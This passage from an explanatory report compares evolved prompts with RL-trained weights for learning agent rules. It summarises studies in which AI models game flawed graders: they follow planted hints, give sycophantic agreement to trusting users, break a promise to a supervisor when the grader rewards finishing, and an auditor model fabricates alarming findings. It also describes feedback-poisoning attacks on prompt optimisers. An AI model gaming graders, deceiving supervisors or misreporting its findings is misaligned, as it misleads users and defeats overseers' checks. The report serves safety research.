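Few of these experiments measured compliance with a constraint, and only one reported it separately. Kim and colleagues tracked whether answers to the search questions followed a required format. Compliance peaked at 97.07% with weight training and 99.98% with harness search, which also needed fewer rollouts. The improved harness emphasised the format more in the prompt and required an answer on the final turn. For a simple stated rule, this result favours changing text and code over training weights. PUPA's score combines privacy with answer quality,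 and the retail and airline tests check only the final state of a database, so these scores don't distinguish broken rules from other mistakes.

None of the experiments taught an agent two rules separately and then tested them together. BeyondAIME and the unfamiliar question collections contain harder or different problems, so results on them are weak evidence of how an agent would handle its first order that is both hazardous and express.

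Nobody tested rule drift either, but Tiwari and colleagues came closest by changing the whole task every 200 steps of a single training run. When the task changed from HoVer to predicting program output, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 21.1% over the next 200 steps, while Fast-Slow Training reached 39.8%. In another test, they trained models on mathematics and then trained them on HoVer with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model that had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning alone fell to almost 0% within 40 steps and never recovered, while the model that had learned it through Fast-Slow Training learned HoVer nearly as well as a fresh model.

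Keeping part of each lesson in text may therefore make the next one easier to train into the weights. A rule change is in one respect a harder test than a switch from mathematics to HoVer, because the agent also has to unlearn the old rule, while the mathematics it learned stays correct.

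## What a learned prompt and a trained model show about the rule learned

To correct an outdated rule, a company first has to work out which rule the agent is following. Prompt evolution produces a prompt that people can read, though it can mislead them about the rule. Because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead, most of the evidence comes from the agent's behavior.

### Reading and editing a prompt

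The HotpotQA agent searches for documents twice. The prompt for its second search began as one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA expanded it into about a page of advice, which Agrawal and colleagues print. Most of the advice is about finding what the first search missed. It also includes an example about a small parish, where the agent should search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That example almost certainly comes from a single training question. A developer can test whether the agent needs it by deleting it and rerunning the selection tasks.

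For the privacy task PUPA, Agrawal and colleagues include an annotated family tree of prompts, from the starting prompt to the best one, showing what each revision added. If a revision adds the sentence "Replace the user's employer with a general description" and the agent then leaks less, the new sentence is the obvious explanation, because the weights haven't changed. But a reflection model can rewrite several sentences at once. To isolate one rule's effect, a developer has to remove it from the finished prompt and rerun the same tasks, checking leakage and answer quality separately.

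A LoRA adapter cannot be read or edited rule by rule, as a prompt can. The difference between two versions is a matrix of numbers, and removing the adapter removes everything it learned.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Reading is most useful when the agent has learned something nobody wanted. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores:

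- In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint at a wrong answer, and the score rewards the agent for following it.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, users ask about delusional ideas. The score rewards agreement if past chats show that the user trusts AI uncritically, and a sensible reply otherwise.
- In Word Chain, the agent links two words through common phrases and then has to list possible flaws in its answer. The grader reads the list, so an honest list can lower the score.

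The next table shows the best GEPA prompt for each kind of hint. The true score always rewards the correct answer, so an agent that follows every hint can't get more than 0.50.

| Hint at a wrong answer | Flawed score | True score | Hints followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake grading code | 0.90 | 0.38 | 98% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 0.89 | 0.39 | 98% |
| Black square beside one option | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
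| Opinion of the user | 0.87 | 0.38 | 96% |
| Earlier answer by the assistant | 0.86 | 0.40 | 94% |
| Leaked answer | 0.90 | 0.38 | 94% |

A flawed score therefore misleads prompt search just as it misleads weight training, but these prompts contain the learned rule in plain words. One includes an order to pick any option with a black square and adds that this rule "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text". A developer who read that line would know the score was broken.

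Biddulph and Carroll compared the prompts with the reasoning that trained models wrote before answering. Among agents that exploited the score often, the prompts described the exploit more consistently than the reasoning did in all three tasks. In Targeted Sycophancy, the trained models rarely wrote why they contradicted some users and agreed with others. Biddulph's post *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* quotes one GEPA prompt for that task, which sorts users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and lists the signs of each.

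The researchers also told a language model which exploit to look for and had it delete the lines about that exploit. The agents then exploited the score less, and their true scores rose.

The comparison has some limits. In most of the GEPA runs, Biddulph and Carroll asked the reflection model to look for exploits, because the models they tried seemed to avoid suggesting any. A separate check suggests that GEPA's prompts are still easier to monitor without that request. They also chose exploits that need no reasoning. Complicated exploits, such as an elaborate way to cheat a coding test, often show up in a model's written reasoning anyway, and they expect prompts to be only about as revealing as that reasoning in such cases.

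A developer who plans to train weights could still run GEPA first, read the prompt for exploits and fix the score before training. This would add relatively few calls to the acting model, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many as GEPA before it converged. Finding no exploit in the prompt wouldn't prove that the score was sound, though. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, which might have found a way to earn reward that GEPA missed.

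Showing the reflection model some answers from a trained model narrowed the gap on at least one task. It also gives the developer a readable guess at what the trained model learned, but the guess may be wrong because two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

### What a reader can miss

A prompt may leave out a rule that the agent follows anyway. In an early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever its prompt contained, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to hide flaws. A good rule can be left out for the same reason. If a model already sends solvent by sea, GEPA may never write "hazardous goods go by sea", and a company that later switches to another model could lose a rule it didn't know it depended on.

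A prompt can also contain rules that do nothing. Biddulph and Carroll wrote a procedure that removes parts of a prompt and keeps the shorter version if it scores well. It cut the prompt about fake grading code from 742 characters to 208, and the flawed score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The deleted text included the instruction to work out the correct answer when a question has no hint, which the model evidently did even without the instruction.

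The hardest phrases to spot are those with effects a reader wouldn't expect. After the clean-up removed the main description of the exploit, leftover phrases in some prompts still caused a little exploitation. In a more extreme case, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA as an attack, searching for text that would make a model do worse. They found harmless-looking text that cut accuracy on AIME mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. No reviewer could have predicted that drop by reading the text, so a developer has to test a prompt as well as review it.

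An agent may fail to follow a rule even when the rule is correct and relevant. In Shahmansoori's tests, for example, an agent named the right service and then chose another. Someone reading the prompt can see which instruction the agent received, but has to check the agent's actions to see whether it complied.

### Tampered feedback

A reviewer also needs to know where a rule came from. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on prompt optimisers using HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Tampering with the feedback raised the rate of successful attacks by up to 48 percentage points, and the optimisers were much less vulnerable to tampering with the queries alone. An attack that used fake rewards, and needed no access to the model that computes the real ones, raised the success rate by 23 points. A simple defence based on highlighting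 cut that increase to 7 points.

The danger for a freight company is a false rule that looks ordinary. Someone who can write to the booking system's error messages could insert "rejected: solvent samples must go by air", and GEPA could turn it into a readable instruction. A reviewer who knows freight law would notice it, but one who relies on GEPA to discover the rules would have no reason to object. If the company kept the message that led to each rule, someone could at least check the source.

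GRPO doesn't use error messages, so this false sentence couldn't affect it. A false score could, and it would leave no suspicious sentence for the company to find.

### What a trained model reveals

The reasoning a trained model writes before it acts is the closest thing it has to a readable prompt, but reinforcement learning can make that reasoning harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that training on automatically checkable rewards allows a model's reasoning to drift without limit from normal language, while supervised fine-tuning does not. Koller also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting expected reward. In the experiments, the drift arose when models learned reasoning tasks that the original model couldn't be prompted to do. Most freight rules need no such new skill, so drift may matter less for them.

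Researchers can also look inside the network. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a monitor that Anthropic ran on the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. This is useful evidence about the model's general tendencies, but it is much less specific than a rule such as "solvent goes by sea".

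A developer can also trace behaviour back to the training data. *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (Ai2, 2026) describes how the company Goodfire linked unwanted behaviour to individual examples from preference training, which shows a model better and worse answers. GRPO learns from the model's own attempts, so a developer would need to keep all of them to try something similar.

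### Passing the grader without holding the constraint

An agent's behaviour may not show which rule it learned, because different rules can produce the same bookings. Suppose the freight grader checks that every order with the "hazardous" box ticked on its form goes by sea. One agent might learn to ship hazardous goods by sea, and another to book a ship whenever the box is ticked. If every training form is correct, both agents earn full reward. They would book differently for a drum of solvent if the box were left blank. If the agent fills in the form itself, it could also learn to leave the box blank and book a cheap flight.

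In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high score through actions the designers didn't intend, as the agent with the blank boxes does. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. An agent is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers leaving a box blank but books a ship because it decides the grader would probably notice. Its booking is correct, but it might choose differently if it thought nobody was checking.

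In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) report reward hacking in a model they trained to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. One early reward measured how concerning the auditor's findings were, and another measured its success at finding planted behaviours. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Rosu and Wang also had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms low.

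### Changing what the model thinks the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues designed a test to separate reward-seeking from ordinary good behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then does what its grader supposedly rewards, the grader has more influence than the leadership.

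The conflict between the two authorities matters because a model given information only about the grader might infer that its users want the same thing. The researchers used documents instead of a sentence in the prompt because a capable model may recognise the sentence as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and must then either break the promise or fail the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

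| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. Across 14 tests of neutral coding-style choices, the grader's average influence also grew during training, while the balance between the other authorities changed much less. The method gave a sensible result on two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

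This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but the o3 results come from a single training run. A researcher writing as vigji ran the test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Perhaps Olmo's training didn't cause reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents failed to change what the model acts on.

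The variety of training tasks may explain some of the difference between models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, for the same compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy, since it can earn reward on any task, unlike a trick that works on only one booking form. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is diverse enough.

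Varying the freight rules during training encourages the agent to read the current rule, but it may also encourage the agent to guess what the grader will check. Both habits give the same result unless the written rule and the grader conflict, so a developer should test the agent on some orders where they conflict.

### What clean trials can establish

Testing works the same way for an evolved prompt and a trained model. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* on each order, independently. The chance of *n* clean orders in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest violation rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

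*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 clean trials, a tester can therefore report a rate below 1%. A single violation in 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Even a rate just under 1% could mean almost 1,000 illegal shipments for a company with 100,000 orders a year.

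The limit applies only to the mix of orders in the test. Suppose one order in 200 is both hazardous and express, and the agent wrongly puts every one of these on a plane. Its overall violation rate is 0.5%, which is still below 1%. The agent could also pass the test, since about 22% of random samples of 300 orders would include no hazardous express order.

To support a claim that the violation rate on hazardous express orders is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 such orders, probably written specially for the test, with no violations on any of them. Testing all 28 pairs of eight conditions this way takes 8,400 trials, and testing all 255 combinations takes 76,500. If the tester spreads 280 trials evenly over the pairs, each pair gets ten, and a pair with no violations in ten trials could still plausibly have a violation rate of up to 26%. Checking more pairs also makes it more likely that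 a bad one passes by chance. For 95% confidence in all 28 limits at once, each pair needs about 630 trials without a violation.

A readable prompt can help the tester choose those trials. If it contains "hazardous goods go by sea" and "express orders go by air" but no priority between them, an obvious first test is an express order of hazardous goods. With trained weights, the tester can look for combinations that were rare in the training data, but they have no list of learned rules to check for conflicts.

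The trials also have to be new and independent. GEPA picks the prompt that did best on the selection tasks, so a clean record on those tasks is partly a result of how the prompt was picked. Running 30 orders ten times each is weaker evidence than running 300 different orders once, because an agent that handles an order correctly once will probably do so again.

Finally, the agent has to behave in the test as it would at work. The late version of o3 broke its promise in 9% of attempts under one description of the grader and 87% under the other. More trials under the first description would have made the 9% estimate more precise without revealing the higher rate. A company can make its test orders as realistic as possible and keep checking a sample of real bookings after the agent starts work.
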